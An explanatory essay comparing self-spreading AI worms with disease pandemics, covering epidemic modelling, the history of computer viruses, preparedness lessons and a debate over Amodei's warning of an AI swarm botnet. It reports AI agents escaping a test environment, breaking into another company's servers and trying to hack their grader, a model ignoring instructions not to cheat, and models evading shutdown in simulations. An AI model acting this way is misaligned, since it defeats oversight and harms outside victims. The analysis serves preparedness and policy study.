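# The cyber-pandemic analogy for AI: self-spreading AI on computer networks compared with disease outbreaks

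## The comparison and the terms it uses

The cyber-pandemic analogy compares an AI system that spreads by itself from computer to computer with a disease that spreads from person to person. People who use the analogy usually have a response in mind too. If such a system began spreading, governments and companies might have to switch off networks, or large parts of them, much as governments closed borders and workplaces in 2020, and then rebuild the machines it had reached. A cyber pandemic is a self-spreading compromise of computers across many countries and sectors at once. AI has not yet caused one. Vighi (2026), in *Preparedness*, an essay critical of warnings of this kind, still described that autumn's cyberattacks as "a series of localised events".

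### Terms from computing

A computer virus is a program that copies itself into other programs and runs when they run. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one computer to another without human help. Unlike a virus, it needs no host program, as the FBI notes in its short history *The Morris Worm*. People often use "virus" for both, but the outbreaks that invite comparison with epidemics have mostly been worms, because a virus in the strict sense usually doesn't spread until somebody passes on or opens an infected file. An AI worm is a worm that uses an AI model to decide how to proceed on each computer it reaches, instead of following a fixed script.

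A botnet is a large set of hijacked devices, usually simple ones, that act together without their owners' knowledge. One hijacked camera can do little, but a few hundred thousand sending traffic to the same website can knock it offline. In March 2026 the US Justice Department, acting with German and Canadian authorities, moved against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices, mostly cameras, video recorders and Wi-Fi routers. The operators had sold access to other criminals and launched hundreds of thousands of attacks, according to 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), a Chinese explainer. A takedown is a coordinated operation, usually by police and companies, that disables a botnet.

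A patch is a software update that closes a security flaw. It is computing's closest equivalent to a vaccine, but it protects only against attacks through that flaw, and only once it has been installed. Installing a patch can also break things. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Is AI Breaking the Internet?*, James Lindsay thought that efforts to patch flaws found by AI had apparently caused a run of technology outages in November 2026. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside. Removing one takes a clean rebuild, which means wiping or replacing compromised machines and restoring them from copies known to be sound.

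An AI agent is an AI model that carries out tasks over many steps with little supervision, using software tools such as a web browser. Model weights are the file of numbers that makes up a trained AI model, and anyone who has the file can run the model on suitable hardware. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People can then run it outside the developer's control, and no one can recall the copies.

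Autonomous replication means an AI system making working copies of itself on other machines without human control. Older computer worms could copy themselves easily because they were small files that any machine of the right type could run. A large AI model is a very big file that needs expensive hardware, so saying that a model copies itself is a much stronger claim than saying that a worm does.

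### Terms from epidemiology

The basic reproduction number, or R0, is the average number of new infections caused by one case when nobody is yet protected. An outbreak grows if R0 is above one and dies out if it is below one. In *What the COVID-19 pandemic teaches us about cybersecurity*, a 2020 article on the World Economic Forum's website, Nicholas Davis put Covid-19's R0 at between two and three without social distancing. Small differences in R0 compound with each round of infection. Starting from a single case, an R0 of 2 gives 1,024 new cases in the tenth round, and an R0 of 3 gives 59,049.

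Comparing a worm with a disease by R0 alone leaves out most of the difference between them, because R0 does not include how long one case takes to produce the next. The doubling time, in which the number of infected people or machines doubles, depends on both. Davis reported that infections in New York state were doubling every three days before lockdown. If the interval between cases is g, the doubling time early in an outbreak is roughly g × ln 2 / ln R0. A disease with an R0 of 2 and an interval of five days therefore doubles every five days. A worm with the same R0 and an interval of one minute doubles every minute, which is 7,200 times as fast, although each case infects the same number of victims.

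A population has herd immunity when enough people are immune that an infection can no longer sustain itself, even though some people remain unprotected. If a share p of the population is immune, each case infects on average R0 × (1 − p) others, which falls below one when p exceeds the threshold of 1 − 1/R0. That threshold is half the population for an R0 of 2, two thirds for 3, and 95% for 20. The computing counterpart of p is the share of machines that have the relevant patch. The formula assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that protection always works, and neither assumption is reliable for computers.

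Quarantine means keeping people who may carry an infection apart from others until the danger has passed. In computing it means cutting a suspect machine off from the network, or locking a suspect file away where it cannot run. Mike Lloyd, a security company's chief technology officer with a doctorate in epidemic modelling, discussed these parallels during the Covid-19 pandemic with Ray Rothrock, a board member of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. Lloyd found contact tracing much harder on a network, because computers talk to so many others and the pattern keeps shifting. He compared it to tracing human contacts if every person on earth flew abroad every day. He also thought that even 95% compliance with basic security hygiene was too little, because an intruder needs only one opening to get into an organisation. This differs from the argument for herd immunity, which concerns whether an infection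 can sustain itself in the wider population.

### From "computer virus" to "cyber pandemic"

The word "virus" entered computer science through Fred Cohen, then a graduate student. In *Experiments with Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1984) dates the idea to 3 November 1983, when he presented it at a weekly seminar on computer security, and credits the name to his teacher, Len Adleman. Other people had already written self-copying programs, but Adleman told WeLiveSecurity (2017) that he and Cohen had not known of them, and nobody at the time had called those programs viruses. Gregory Benford's story "The Scarred Man" had used the term in 1970, according to DShield's *Computer viruses are celebrating their 40th birthday (well, 54th, really)*. Scientific American lists two 1970s novels in which software moves unnoticed from one computer to the next, John Brunner's *The Shockwave Rider* and Thomas Ryan's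 *The Adolescence of P-1*.

Cohen borrowed ideas from biology as well as the word "virus". He defined a virus as a program that infects other programs by changing them to include "a possibly evolved copy of itself", and he wrote of "disinfecting" files after his experiments. When he measured how people on a shared computer exchanged programs, he found that a few "social" users did most of the sharing, so protecting them would greatly slow a virus. He then applied this finding to biology, suggesting that protecting a few social individuals might also slow the spread of disease.

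Cohen (1984), in *Cure of Computer Viruses*, also found a limit to the comparison. Preventing infection might be impossible wherever people want to share programs freely, so he followed "the biological analogy" to the idea of a cure, which requires detection. Suppose a detector could correctly determine whether any given program was a virus. One could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and infects others only if the result is "harmless". If the detector classifies this program as a virus, the program infects nothing and the result is wrong. If the detector classifies it as harmless, the program infects others and the result is wrong again. So no procedure can be right about every program. Antivirus software can still be right most of the time, but this proof has no parallel in medicine, because a germ cannot run a laboratory test on itself and act on the result. The journal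 version, *Computer Viruses* (Cohen, 1987), concluded that defence was infeasible in large classes of systems.

Five years after the seminar, the internet had its first major outbreak. At around 8:30 in the evening of 2 November 1988, Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm from a computer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The FBI estimates in *The Morris Worm* that it hit about 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then connected to the internet within 24 hours. Morris seems to have meant no damage. The consultancy Eraneos (2026) describes the program as an attempt to learn how big the internet was, which went wrong partly because the worm could infect the same machine repeatedly, until the accumulated copies slowed the machine badly. When Morris realised what was happening, he tried to warn system administrators, but his messages could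 not get through, according to an account published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. The worm had clogged the channel people would have used to coordinate a response, a problem with no good equivalent in disease.

Epidemic language has become common in security work: machines are "infected", files go into "quarantine", and staff are trained in "cyber hygiene". The phrase "cyber pandemic" spread in 2020, when Covid-19 made the comparison easy to understand. The pandemic had pushed work and daily life online within weeks, and the World Economic Forum's *Dramatic Rise of Cybersecurity Risks from COVID-19 Prompts Action Plan* (2020), a press release of 26 May, warned of "unprecedented digital dependency". Davis's article followed about a week later. By 2 June Think Digital Partners (2020), a trade publication, was repeating the article's call to prepare for a "COVID-like global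 cyber pandemic". The article is often taken for the Forum's own position, but it carries a note that the views are the author's alone.

Davis imagined a self-spreading attack through flaws for which no patch yet existed, a "cyber lockdown" in which every vulnerable device came off the internet, and a "digital vaccine" that would end it. He thought such an event "probably as inevitable as a future disease pandemic". In his scenario, 30% of infected systems would spread the virus without showing symptoms, half would keep running, but badly, 15% would lose all their data and 5% would never work again. Davis got these percentages by supposing that the attack "mirrored the pathology" of the coronavirus. No one had measured them on any malicious software, and there is no particular reason to expect a worm to affect computers in the same proportions as a respiratory disease affects people.

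The best-known statement came the following month from Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, at Cyber Polygon (2020), an international online security exercise. He spoke of a comprehensive cyberattack that would halt power, transport, hospitals and society as a whole, and said that Covid-19 would then look like "a small disturbance in comparison to a major cyberattack". The Sociable, a technology news site, reported this as a warning of a coming "cyber pandemic", but the passage it quotes does not contain that phrase or mention anything that spreads by itself. Unlike Davis, who compared how the two kinds of disaster spread, Schwab compared their size.

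The Austrian fact-checkers Mimikama later traced social media posts that presented the remark as Schwab announcing a planned attack. One post added that people would afterwards need a biometric ID to get online. Milder distortions are also common. Vighi, writing in December 2026, quotes Schwab as predicting that a cyberattack "will make Covid-19 look like a small disturbance", but Schwab had used the conditional.

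### What AI changed

Throughout this period, the programs being compared to diseases were fixed. The people who wrote the Morris worm, or WannaCry, which locked files on computers in about 150 countries in 2017, decided in advance which flaws it would use and how it would spread. Defenders who understood one copy therefore understood them all, and a patch for those flaws blocked every copy.

In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto built a prototype AI worm. According to Eraneos, it examined each machine it reached and worked out an approach on the spot. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* (Mogensen 2026) reported that it learned as it spread. *You can't patch your way out of it* (Page 2026) reported that it made decisions traditionally left to human hackers, though not every expert Page consulted was alarmed. The researchers ran the worm on a closed network where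 they had planted known flaws, and it discovered no new ones. *AI Worms* (Mousicos 2026) reported that AI worms were on Anthropic's list of new threats by October.

Adaptation makes AI worms more like pathogens than most earlier worms were. Pathogens change, which is why last year's flu vaccine may not work this year, while most worms until now have spread as identical copies. Cohen's "possibly evolved copy" is a more literal description now than it was in 1984. But a pathogen changes by random mutation over many generations, and spreads further if a mutation happens to help, whereas an AI worm can change its approach in a single step to suit the machine it is attacking. A machine patched against one flaw is immune to a worm that uses only that flaw, but may not be immune to a worm that can look for another. The share of protected machines, which herd immunity calculations depend on, therefore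 no longer has one clear value.

AI also changed who or what might start an outbreak. In July 2026, OpenAI's models got out of a test environment and broke into the servers of another AI company, Hugging Face (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). Nobody had told them to attack that company. Two months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that a more capable swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a botnet within 6 to 12 months.

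Since then, writers have also used the comparison more loosely. Azhar (2026) wrote in *The internet's Wuhan moment*, "It is January 2020 all over again," about a general wave of AI-assisted attacks on software. Vighi quotes the Cambridge computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who expects something "potentially as dramatic as Covid". Both could be right even if each attack were a separate break-in by a different group. But R0, doubling time and herd immunity apply only if compromised machines compromise others.

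The dispute over that narrower claim involves several questions. One is whether the speed of old worms is any guide to that of an AI system that has to stop and compute. Another is feasibility. John Thickstun of Cornell told Ortutay that very little of the world's computing infrastructure could host today's most capable models, while Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage. People also disagree about whether defenders could contain an outbreak without a general shutdown, and about what rebuilding would take if they could not. The last question concerns the research itself. Honigsbaum (2026), in *Regulate or die!*, likens the warnings about AI to the dispute over gain-of-function research, which means experiments that give an organism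 new or stronger abilities. In the policy debate, the term refers to experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily or do more harm.

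## The case for treating an AI breach like a pandemic

The case for the comparison is mostly about timing. When an outbreak keeps doubling, a response that comes five doublings late faces 32 times as many infections. In early 2020, governments that waited for hospitals to fill missed the weeks when the outbreak was small. People who compare an AI breach with a pandemic expect the same mistake. They argue that the easier options will be gone by the time anyone can prove that a system is spreading, so governments and companies should agree in advance on who may disconnect what and how to rebuild afterwards.

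Different writers have supplied different parts of this argument, which runs roughly as follows. A laboratory trains AI agents that can break into computers, perhaps to study the danger, which is why Honigsbaum draws a comparison with gain-of-function research. The agents escape and take over machines faster than people can clean them. Because the agents can change their approach, a patch that stops them in one place may not stop them in another. Governments must then either let the spread continue or switch off networks that hospitals, banks and food suppliers depend on. They have to clean whatever they switch off before reconnecting it, since one surviving copy could start the outbreak again. The conclusion follows only if all of these steps hold, and most public warnings rely on only one or two of them.

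### The parts and their counterparts

Vighi, though a critic of such warnings, finds three resemblances between an AI-driven cyber crisis and Covid: contagion, shutdown and a lack of preparation. He argues that contagion depends on concentration. Businesses and governments everywhere run on a small set of operating systems and cloud services, so a single flaw exposes many of them at once. He lists an attack from the autumn of 2026 in which a malicious script inserted into the software of one supplier, Optimizely, put visitors to the websites of 178 organisations at risk. The organisations were exposed through their shared supplier rather than by infecting one another, so the case is closer to cholera from a contaminated pump than to influenza.

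The table sets the main parts of a disease pandemic beside their nearest counterparts on a network.

| In a disease pandemic | On a network | How well the pair fits |
|---|---|---|
| Pathogen | The self-copying program and, for an AI worm, the model that directs it | Loosely: the model may have to run on different hardware from the machine under attack |
| Host | A computer, phone or router | Well: identical software makes machines more alike than people are |
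| Transmission | Network connections and shared suppliers | Partly: distance hardly matters, and one supplier can expose thousands of customers |
| Symptomless spread | A compromised machine that goes on working normally | Well, although administrators can inspect healthy-looking machines cheaply |
| Variants | Copies that approach different machines in different ways | Partly: the change can come in one step, without generations of mutation |
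| Immunity | An installed patch | Partly: recovery alone gives a machine no protection |
| Overloaded hospitals | Security firms and suppliers with more victims than they can help | Well, except that a computer can wait, switched off, and a patient cannot |
| Nurses and doctors falling ill | Responders whose own devices the attack has reached | Well |
| Lockdown | Switching off networks | Partly: a shutdown also blocks the route by which fixes arrive |

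Symptomless spread is probably the most important part of the argument. Shostack and Dykstra (2024), in *Handling Pandemic-Scale Cyber Threats*, point out that pandemic planners had expected contagious people to have a fever or a cough, which would let airports screen travellers and slow the first wave. But people could spread Covid without symptoms. Even if officials isolated every patient at the first symptom, they would miss the share s of transmission that happens earlier. Each case would then infect R0 × s others on average, so the outbreak would keep growing whenever s is larger than 1/R0. For a disease with an R0 of 3, it would grow if more than a third of transmission happened before symptoms.

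For a worm, s could be close to one, because a program need not disturb the machine it runs on. The Morris worm was noticed only because it disrupted machines by accident. If s is near one, waiting for machines to malfunction achieves almost nothing, so defenders have to look for the infection itself. They have an advantage over doctors in 2020, who were short of tests for months. Computers keep records of what they have run and connected to, and checking ten thousand computers can take less effort than swabbing ten thousand people.

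There is already some evidence that cyberattacks can overload security companies as a pandemic overloads hospitals. Vighi reports that the autumn's attacks led major security companies to turn away clients. Those attacks were separate incidents, and many targeted large organisations that could pay for help. A self-spreading attack would also reach small firms and households, and Shostack and Dykstra expect that many people would need in-person help even to install or reconfigure software.

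### What would make an event pandemic-scale

Shostack and Dykstra, two American security specialists, have developed the pandemic comparison further than most. They wrote before the current argument about AI agents, and they focus on how a country would cope with such an event, whatever its cause. They call an event pandemic-scale if it forces everyone in a large group to change how they live or do business for a month or more. They also include events that violate long-standing assumptions. Size alone does not qualify an event. They note that data breaches have kept growing, yet most customers of the affected companies have carried on as before.

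They explain the criteria with examples. "Every member of a large group" means, in practice, that the security team cannot do the cleanup alone. A change of behaviour has to go beyond following some instructions once. A serious flaw in Bluetooth might qualify if people had to turn off every device that uses it and find other ways to do the same things. Damage that calls for new manufacturing could take months or years to repair. An example of a broken assumption would be the failure of a major encryption method that nearly all secure communication relies on.

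Most well-known incidents fail this test. Shostack and Dykstra exclude Code Red and Slammer, two fast worms of the early 2000s, and the Mirai botnet's attack on Dyn, a company that helps direct internet traffic. They also exclude the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from a security company crashed Windows computers around the world. They cite, without endorsing, an estimate that the outage affected 674,000 organisations, but for most people the remedy was a single set of steps. They conclude that no cyber threat has yet been comparable to Covid in scale and impact, and decline to judge how likely one is.

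The imagined scenarios mostly involve hardware. A chip flaw that drove customers out of shared data centres might force cloud companies to design, build and install new machines. If a flaw required replacing thousands of the large routers at the core of the internet, demand could exhaust stocks and exceed the capacity of factories that build a handful a day. The chip shortage during Covid, which cut car production by an estimated 9.5 million vehicles, is a partial precedent.

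This criterion depends on the response an event demands, not on how it spreads. Shostack and Dykstra allow for threats that are not communicable at all, including a severe solar storm. A chip flaw that did not spread could therefore qualify, while a worm that reached ten million computers would not if one update eliminated it within a week. Shostack and Dykstra also say that the threats they have in mind are novel, highly transmissible, capable of serious complications and quick to reach the whole world, and that one can imagine malware with all four properties. But a fast-spreading AI worm would not count as pandemic-scale unless it also left people unable to trust their machines for weeks.

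### Six lessons from Covid-19

Shostack and Dykstra draw six lessons for the practical part of their argument from *Lessons from the Covid War*, a 2023 book by the Covid Crisis Group. The group is a panel of American experts who organized themselves when no official commission appeared.

The first is that a response needs trustworthy statistics, and nobody can build the systems to collect them after the emergency has begun. American health data was in poor shape in 2020, when some reports still arrived by fax, but at least doctors had a legal or professional duty to report certain diseases. Data on computers is much poorer. Even Microsoft would struggle to say how many Windows machines exist, let alone what share of them have the latest patches. That share is the p in the herd immunity formula, so nobody could do the calculation for most software. Shostack and Dykstra suggest that a government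 body such as the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) could collect these figures, and they mention an existing proposal for a Bureau of Cyber Statistics.

Informal networks also matter. During Covid, a pharmacist on the government's vaccine programme helped work out how private pharmacy chains could distribute hundreds of millions of doses. Security specialists already rely on private chat groups and personal contacts, as the people who fought the Morris worm did in 1988. Shostack and Dykstra ask whether the law should protect employees who break confidentiality agreements to share useful information in a crisis. They also warn that some volunteers with unusual ideas will be cranks and others brilliant, and that it may be hard to tell them apart.

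Unclear responsibilities slow the response to a breach, and in the United States cybersecurity is at least as fragmented as health care. Separate agencies handle policy, crime, intelligence, standards and defence, and regulators for medical devices, pipelines and banks each have their own rules. CISA leads the defence of civilian federal agencies' computers, but it is unclear whether it would lead the response if every smartphone had the same flaw.

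The lesson about communication recalls how Morris's worm blocked his own warnings. Television, radio and newspapers now depend on networked computers too, so an attack on the internet could cut them off. The response to an attack would also depend on public trust. Politicians who ignored their own rules and groups that profited from medical misinformation weakened the response to Covid, and Shostack and Dykstra see no reason to expect better behaviour in a cyber crisis.

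Plans can exist and still be useless. The Covid Crisis Group complained that the American pandemic playbook "did not actually diagram any plays". Shostack and Dykstra knew of no government or industry plan for a cyber event of the size they describe. The Department of Homeland Security held nine national cyber exercises between 2006 and 2024, and its review of the 2022 exercise found that national plans had "limited impact or influence on private sector response". That is a bad sign because private companies own most of the machines.

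The last lesson is that social conditions or other epidemics can make an epidemic worse, which epidemiologists call a syndemic. Covid did more harm to people who were already poor or ill. A cyber event would likewise do more harm to organisations with old equipment and no security staff. Flaws can also cluster, so that one break-in makes several others possible.

### The limits they concede

Shostack and Dykstra acknowledge that the metaphor has limits, and they think computers have some advantages over people. Large software makers already send out patches routinely, although the systems that deliver them might not work during a cyber-pandemic. Wiped machines can also be restored. After an attack erased 30,000 computers at the oil company Saudi Aramco, staff were able to reinstall them. Had the attackers overwritten the firmware, the basic software that starts a computer, Aramco might have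 needed 30,000 new ones. A disease can leave people half-recovered for years, as Long Covid does, but Shostack and Dykstra regard a machine as more or less either infected or not.

They think networks are worse off in other respects. Most devices exist to connect to others, so a threat can travel very far very quickly, and the world might not get the three months of warning it had as Covid emerged. They value the pandemic comparison partly because it shows how badly the response went even with that warning.

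The comparison seems strongest as an argument for preparation. Five of the six lessons, and much of the sixth, would apply equally to an attack by a foreign army or a failure with no attacker. They are reasons to improve statistics, clarify authority and test plans, but they are not evidence that a self-spreading AI system is likely.

### Amodei's warning

Amodei's argument concerns likelihood. He posted his essay on 12 September 2026. Franzen (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* that he paired the warning with a commitment by his company to take the first step of a plan for slowing AI down. He started from the Hugging Face incident. In his description, the agents acted as a swarm, sacrificing individual agents for the group, and tried to break into the system that was grading their work. The incident did little economic damage and hurt no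 one.

He thinks that reassurance is misplaced because it confuses capability with misalignment, the gap between what a system pursues and what its developers wanted. In his view, the July swarm was already badly misaligned, and only its limited capability kept the damage small. He adds that AI has been improving drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. If capability keeps growing at that rate and misalignment stays the same, he thinks a similar swarm could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" in 6 to 12 months. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects the scale to grow from there unless developers add the necessary guardrails. He also rejects the idea that one careless company was to blame, since milder incidents had occurred across the industry, including at Anthropic.

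Counting from publication, Amodei's window runs from March to September 2027, so it has not yet opened. He presents the scenario as a worry about what a swarm "could be capable of", without giving a probability. His inference also assumes that targets will not become harder to break into as fast as swarms become more capable. He does not consider this in the botnet passage, but two months later he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the same AI systems, used well, would probably be among the best tools for defending against careless or malicious ones. Experts who spoke to Sabin doubted that the botnet was feasible at all.

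The warning sentence also does not define "the entire internet", which could mean most connected devices or only enough of them to control the rest. It does not explain how the dollar figure was derived or indicate how long a "persistent" botnet would survive attempts to remove it.

Amodei's description leaves open how the botnet would grow, which is the most important gap for the pandemic comparison. If a fixed group of agents, running on a company's own servers, breaks into k machines a day, it holds about k × t machines after t days. That number may be very large, but it grows linearly, and cutting off the servers ends the growth. If each captured machine instead helps to capture others, the total grows in proportion to its size, and switching off the original servers makes little difference once the outbreak is under way. Only the second case is an epidemic. Amodei's concern applies to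 both, since a central swarm could also do enormous damage, but the case for responding as one would to a disease depends on which kind of growth occurs.

Vighi writes that Amodei has recently made "the same point" as Klaus Schwab, who said in 2020 that a cyberattack could be worse than Covid-19, but he doesn't quote Amodei or say where he made it. The botnet passage cannot be the source, at least not directly, because it gives the damage in dollars and doesn't mention disease. Its figure of hundreds of billions would also make the attack a smaller disaster than Covid, at least at first, since estimates of Covid's economic cost run to many trillions. Amodei does use a biological comparison elsewhere in the essay, but for a different purpose. He says that slowing down in 2023 to study the alignment of the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology through experiments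 on bacteria.

In a CBS interview on 13 September, Amodei said that people had tried to use Anthropic's models to develop biological weapons, which is a separate danger from anything that spreads between computers. *Anthropic CEO谈放缓AI研发*, by 龙, summarised the interview for Chinese readers. Asked whether the situation was a five-alarm fire, Amodei called it a warning sign but no reason to panic or switch everything off. He was also sceptical of relying on an off switch for AI models, because a sufficiently powerful model could evade shutdown, as had happened in simulations. He preferred several imperfect safeguards, stacked like slices of Swiss cheese so that the holes do not line up. Public-health writers had used the same comparison in 2020 for masks, distancing and ventilation.

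His proposals aim to prevent an outbreak. He wants independent evaluators working inside AI companies with the same kind of access as employees, then common safety standards and limits on the pace of development among companies in democratic countries, and finally an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. In November he added principles for legislation, including mandatory risk assessments and speed limits to prevent AI from taking over its own improvement entirely. These measures are closer to laboratory safety than to lockdown planning. If he is right to doubt that off switches would work, prevention matters more.

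### Lawrence and the attack on the benefits system

Neil Lawrence, the Cambridge computer scientist, made his comparison with Covid explicitly in a Times Radio interview that Vighi quotes. An attack on the UK's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays pensions and benefits, prompted the comparison. The department took systems offline on 27 November 2026. Two days later, McKeon (2026), in *Cyber attacks could become more frequent, minister warns after DWP incident*, reported that they were still down and that a senior minister expected further attacks on government services. On 30 November, the fourth day on which claimants could not use the online services, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that AI had enabled the attack. He cited the "speed and nature of the activity" as evidence, according to Bot Mutiny's *DWP Cyber-Attack Enabled by AI, PM Burnham Says* (2026), a summary of the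 Guardian's reporting. He said there was no sign so far that the attackers had taken personal data, and investigators had not said who they were.

Lawrence chose Covid because "Covid is an issue of national resilience". He wanted leaders to deal with weaknesses at their source and to stop treating the subject as a passing debate about technology. His argument uses the part of the analogy about shutdowns and leaves out contagion. Officials have described an attempt to get into one department's systems, and pensioners lost access to a service because that department went offline, not because anything had spread to them. Lawrence's point still holds, because a country that cannot keep its benefits system online through one break-in would have serious trouble with twenty in the same week. Vighi adds that the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security,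 has told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years.

### What former officials feared

In February 2026, months before the Hugging Face incident, seven former officials and security experts described their worst cases for Axios' *The Big One*, and none of them compared the danger to a pandemic. Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary, feared that AI would help adversaries get deep into sensitive systems faster, turn off the power and disable the backups. Michael Sulmeyer, formerly responsible for cyber policy at the Pentagon, worried most about hospitals. Michael Hayden, a former CIA director, was sure that an attack on an unprecedented scale would come, perhaps in one year, perhaps in five. Others thought a series of smaller attacks could be just as dangerous as one big one. Jen Easterly, who used to run CISA, thought AI worsened old weaknesses,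 such as insecure software and too much trust in automation, more than it created new ones.

Paul Nakasone, the former head of the National Security Agency, described the scenario closest to Amodei's, in which a state that has already broken into the systems behind another country's food or water loses control of an AI agent and accidentally causes an outage. He said states normally refrain from such attacks on the United States because they expect retaliation, and not only in cyberspace. The threat of retaliation doesn't prevent accidents, however. Axios found that the experts generally thought accidental escalation at least as likely as a deliberate strike, which gives the disease comparison some support because viruses can't be deterred either.

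Kevin Mandia, founder of the security firm Mandiant, expected the big attack to be narrower, hitting a few targets or one industry, such as utilities, communications, health care or transport, because it makes no sense for an attacker to use its best weapons on everything at once. This argument works well for armies and criminals, who have aims and limited means. It is weaker for the kind of event Amodei describes, in which no one chose the targets and the swarm might need very little effort to take over one more machine.

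## The case against the comparison

Critics object to the comparison on three grounds. Some think an AI system is unlikely to spread across the internet at all. Others say that if one did, it would behave so unlike a disease that the lessons of the COVID-19 pandemic would mislead people. A third group asks who makes the comparison and what they gain from it. These objections are independent, so the comparison could be sound even if everyone who made it had a financial interest in a security company.

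### Whether it could happen

Three days after Amodei published his warning, Sabin asked security specialists about it for Axios, and several found it hard to believe. Numa Dhamani, head of machine learning at the phone-security company iVerify, said taking over the entire internet would be expensive and nearly impossible, even for AI agents. The internet is made up of many networks that run on different technologies, so there is no single system to take over. She thought it was more useful to ask "what 'take over' means operationally".

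The networks differ from one another, but the software on them is much less varied. Handler (2020), in *The 5×5*, a feature for the Atlantic Council, asked five experts how computer worms differ from diseases. One of them, Bill Woodcock of the internet infrastructure organisation Packet Clearing House, counted 1.3 billion copies of Android and 280 million Windows users, each group spread across only a few versions. He reckoned that the average operating system was identical to tens of millions of others, while the only people who share a genome are identical siblings. Dhamani's point is therefore a strong reason to doubt that one flaw could expose every machine, but a much weaker reason to doubt that one could expose a hundred million. Conficker, which Handler describes as the most widespread worm in history, infected ten million at most.

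Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that an AI swarm's need for a model and computers to run it is "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet." An ordinary botnet costs its operators very little because the hijacked devices do the work. The developer of a commercial model can cut off a swarm that uses it, and even with an open-weight model somebody has to pay for the computing.

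In epidemiology, a dead-end host can catch an infection but can't pass it on. People are dead-end hosts for West Nile virus because they almost never carry enough virus to infect a mosquito that bites them. A router or an office laptop may also be a dead end for an AI worm that has to run its model on the machines it captures. Suppose each copy breaks into 20 machines, and one in 100 machines can run the model. Each copy then produces 0.2 new copies on average, so an outbreak that starts with one copy would die out after breaking into about 25 machines.

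John Thickstun objects that very few computers could host today's most capable models. He told Ortutay that the fear would seem more realistic if there were evidence that such a model could copy itself to other systems, so that people would be shutting it down in one place while it appeared in another. But the share of computers that can host a model depends on the model. It is larger for small models than for the best ones, and the worm that Page described in June was cheap, although it spread only on a test network.

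Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, gave Ortutay a different reply. He said an AI system might end up running on a cloud company's hardware, where its developer could no longer switch it off. This answers the point about hijacked laptops, but the cloud company could still stop the system, because it keeps records and expects payment. Lee's objection also applies only to worms that need a model as they spread, and AI can help people write ordinary worms, which don't. Sabin mentions one that researchers at the company Calif built with AI's help, which could spread from one WeChat account to another. Defenders would then face a familiar kind of worm, though perhaps more of them.

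Greg Notch, chief technology officer of the security company Expel, objected to the argument itself, saying that anyone can invent "an endless amount of science-fiction plots" without having to show how the world gets from the idea to the event. He has a point, since the only step Amodei gives between the Hugging Face break-in and an event affecting the whole internet is that AI is improving quickly. But a complete and correct account of the missing steps would be dangerous to publish, so outsiders can't tell from their absence alone whether the argument is weak or Amodei is being careful.

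The evidence at the start of the argument is also disputed. Sabin notes that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a hacking test before release, with their safety classifiers, the filters meant to block dangerous activity, switched off. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how a commercial product behaves, though it may be a better guide to how an open-weight model behaves after someone removes its safeguards. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, has seen attackers turn to open models after running into the safeguards on Claude, the company's model.

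Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, rejected the idea that the agents had gone rogue. "AI agents did exactly what they were trained to do," he told Ortutay. He considered the test environment extremely lax and said the agents communicated because training had rewarded them for it. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security company SentinelOne, who sits on an OpenAI advisory council, called the episode negligence. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Newport objected to commentators' inflammatory language about secret civilizations and a conspiracy.

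*The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes the opposite view of the same events. It describes a model that rationalised away explicit instructions not to cheat or use the internet. Misra could still be right, because training can reward what an instruction forbids. If he is, companies can make a repeat less likely by changing what they reward and securing their test environments, which is a good reason to lower estimates of the risk. But his explanation doesn't much weaken the disease comparison, because viruses have no agenda either, and agents that escaped through negligence would not spread more slowly than agents that escaped on purpose.

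Probably the best reply to these doubts is that a swarm could do great harm without taking over everything. Rahul Madduluri told Sabin that agents would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to have a global effect. Jack Nelson, head of information security at the software company Ivanti, said a swarm "does not need to be perfect to be dangerous". Thousands of agents making good-enough decisions at machine speed could cause serious disruption. This argument is persuasive about the damage but gives less support to the comparison with a pandemic, because harm that reaches customers through a shared supplier, as in the Optimizely attack, isn't contagion.

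### Where machines differ from patients

People and computers differ in many ways. If an AI did spread itself across computer networks, a difference would matter for policy only when knowing about it would change what a government did.

The ability to restore machines from copies easily passes that test. Tom Johansmeyer, an insurance specialist who studies cyber risk, has centred several articles on it. *What everyone misses when it comes to cyber attacks* (Johansmeyer, 2023) argued that the war in Ukraine had involved fewer cyberattacks than expected because such attacks achieve so little, partly because victims can reverse them. He later contrasted them with Hurricane Ida, which left tens of thousands of separate places to repair, some of them hard to reach. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp, 2026), a technology commentator's attack on that September's warnings, similarly argues that most large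 financial institutions keep backups unconnected to any network, so an AI system loose on the internet could not simply wipe out everyone's records.

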